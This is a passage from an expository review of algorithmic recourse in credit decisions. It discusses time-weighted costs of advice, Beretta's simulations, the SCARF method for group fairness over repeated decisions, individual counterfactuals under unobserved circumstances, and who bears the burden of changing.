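where λ is the price of a unit of time. It might be higher for someone close to retirement.

If an effect travels along several paths, its time can be calculated as an average of the path times, weighted by the strength of each path. Another option is to use the longest time, but a single slow and unimportant path could then determine the result. For example, suppose education affects creditworthiness along one path of strength 0.6 that takes 4 years and another of strength 0.2 that takes 6. The weighted average is (0.6 × 4 + 0.2 × 6) / 0.8 = 4.5 years. An applicant with a deadline can instead set a maximum time, which rules out slower changes.

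Beretta simulated 10,000 applicants, using equations based on the German Credit data set, to test whether advice that ignores time favours slow changes. One unit of effort put into education raised the credit score by 0.181, compared with 0.137 for income, 0.087 for a better job and 0.066 for savings. A method that ignored time would therefore recommend education, even though income can usually rise sooner.

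This result depends heavily on the chosen equations. In these equations, a change to education with a cost of one unit raises income by 24, while a direct change to income with the same cost raises it by at most 4. With equations from an earlier study, income did better than education, at 0.058 compared with 0.000. Beretta replaced those equations because their noise made the effect of any reasonable change negligible.

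The experiment does not test the time-weighted cost, but its results show how that cost could change the advice. About 1.32 units spent on income have the same effect as one unit spent on education. If education took four years longer than income, income would become the better choice when each year of waiting added more than 0.08 units to the cost.

A penalty for waiting makes slow changes less attractive, but it does not show whether they will still be enough. In the worked example, it would count the three years against the degree but would not account for the applicant needing a gain of 7 instead of 5. A bank would need both the waiting times and a forecast.

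### A sequence of changes for many applicants

Advice can also aim to narrow gaps between groups. Gumucio and Zhang (2026), in *Algorithmic recourse in sequential decision-making for long-term fairness*, present SCARF, which plans a series of changes for each person over repeated decisions and keeps the total cost of all changes within a budget. Unlike the methods in the section on repeated loans, it does not change the decision rule.

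SCARF combines four models. A classifier makes the decisions, and a generative network, adapted from the one Hu and colleagues used for lending, simulates how attributes change afterwards. Another network uses a causal graph to calculate how a change to one attribute affects the others. The last model proposes the changes and is trained to reduce the difference in approval rates at each step, the distance between the groups' attributes, and the distance of everyone's predictions from approval.

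Gumucio and Zhang tested SCARF on one fully synthetic data set and one based on the Taiwanese credit-card data from the studies of repeated loans. On the synthetic data, the distance between the groups' attributes shrank over time under SCARF but grew rapidly under a classifier trained only for equal approval rates. SCARF's approval gap was slightly larger than that classifier's at first but similar by the end. On the Taiwanese data, SCARF kept the groups' attributes closer together than most of the other methods did. Larger budgets reduced the gaps in both attributes and approval rates. SCARF's average accuracy on the synthetic data was 0.86, compared with 0.84 for a rival method that changes the classifier, but the rival's accuracy varied by 0.04, so the difference is weak evidence that SCARF is more accurate.

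SCARF does not require the equations in advance, but it has to learn them from records in which nobody followed any advice. The causal graph helps only if it is correct. Gumucio and Zhang supplied the graph for the synthetic data and estimated one for the Taiwanese data. When no graph is available, they claim only that the simulated histories are plausible. As in the study by Hu and colleagues, the tests use the same learned simulator as the training.

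Gumucio and Zhang also prove that if each further unit of help adds less than the one before, spreading help over several steps is at least as good as giving it all at the last one. For example, if the gain is the square root of the amount spent, a budget of 4 yields 2 when spent all at once and 4 when spent in four equal parts. But they assume that people's attributes stay the same without help, so the proof does not cover the worked example, where debt payments keep rising, or their own simulations, in which each group's attributes drift.

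### One person's unobserved circumstances

A bank can use averages to estimate how a new rule would affect its applicants, but advising one applicant requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would happen to that particular person after a change. The standard calculation infers the person's unobserved circumstances from their present attributes, makes the change, and recalculates everything else with those circumstances held fixed.

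Suppose people without a certain qualification earn 40 on average and people with it earn 50, and the effect is causal. An applicant without it earns 32. If unobserved circumstances add to or subtract from income, this applicant's circumstances subtract 8, and the qualification would raise their income to 42. If they multiply income, the applicant earns 80% of the average, and the qualification would raise their income only to 40. With a cut-off of 41, an applicant who followed advice to get the qualification would be accepted in the first case but not in the second, although the causal graph is the same.

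Records could help here, because the two equations imply different spreads of income among qualified people. In other cases, no amount of data is enough. Beretta describes a drug that helps 90% of patients and harms the other 10%, so that 90% are healthy with it and 10% without it. The rates would be the same if the drug helped 80% and made no difference to the other 20%, half of whom were healthy anyway. Even a perfect randomised trial could not distinguish these cases, so a doctor could not tell whether the drug harms anyone.

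Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) that advice cannot be guaranteed to work unless the true structural equations are known. If only the graph is known, they suggest using the average effect of a change on people similar to the applicant. De Toni and colleagues' forecast-based algorithm does this too. Such advice works on average for similar people but may not work for the applicant.

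Delay makes individual advice harder still, because some of the circumstances that will matter have not happened yet. De Toni and colleagues prove that the exact counterfactual for a future date can be recovered only if chance plays no part in how attributes change. In their simulations, individual advice worked less often as the noise increased, even when the equations were known and there was no trend.

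*Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) lets a person's unobserved circumstances partly persist and partly change between applications. If half of the −8 persisted on average, the applicant with the qualification could expect to earn 46. Under certain stability conditions, researchers can estimate the effects of advice from ordinary records by using a copula, a model of how strongly two quantities vary together. With data on the same people before and after acting on advice, researchers can test that model and, if it fails, estimate the effects without it.

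### Who bears the cost

All these methods leave the bank's rule in place and expect the applicant to change. One objection is that this puts the burden of correction on the applicant, even if the rule was wrong about them or earlier refusals had kept their score low. Waiting adds to that burden. Beretta notes that advice with the same calculated cost can take one applicant much longer to follow than another, and that long waits can further disadvantage groups that are already worse off.

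Gumucio and Zhang write that people naturally want to improve their chances and that agencies can help them with training, career counselling and mentoring. They present this help as a complement to fairer decision rules. De Toni and colleagues add that advice could encourage people who have stopped applying because they expect another refusal.

This reply is convincing if the change makes the applicant better able to repay and someone else covers much of the cost. SCARF's budget limits the total cost but does not specify who pays it. If the rule is wrong about an applicant, the bank should correct the rule.

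A bank could also take on some of the risk of delay by promising to judge the next application under the rule in force when it gave the advice. In the worked example, this would protect the applicant from the higher threshold after retraining but not from rising debt payments. To cover those too, the bank would have to promise a loan to anyone who completed the degree and accept the extra defaults that might follow.
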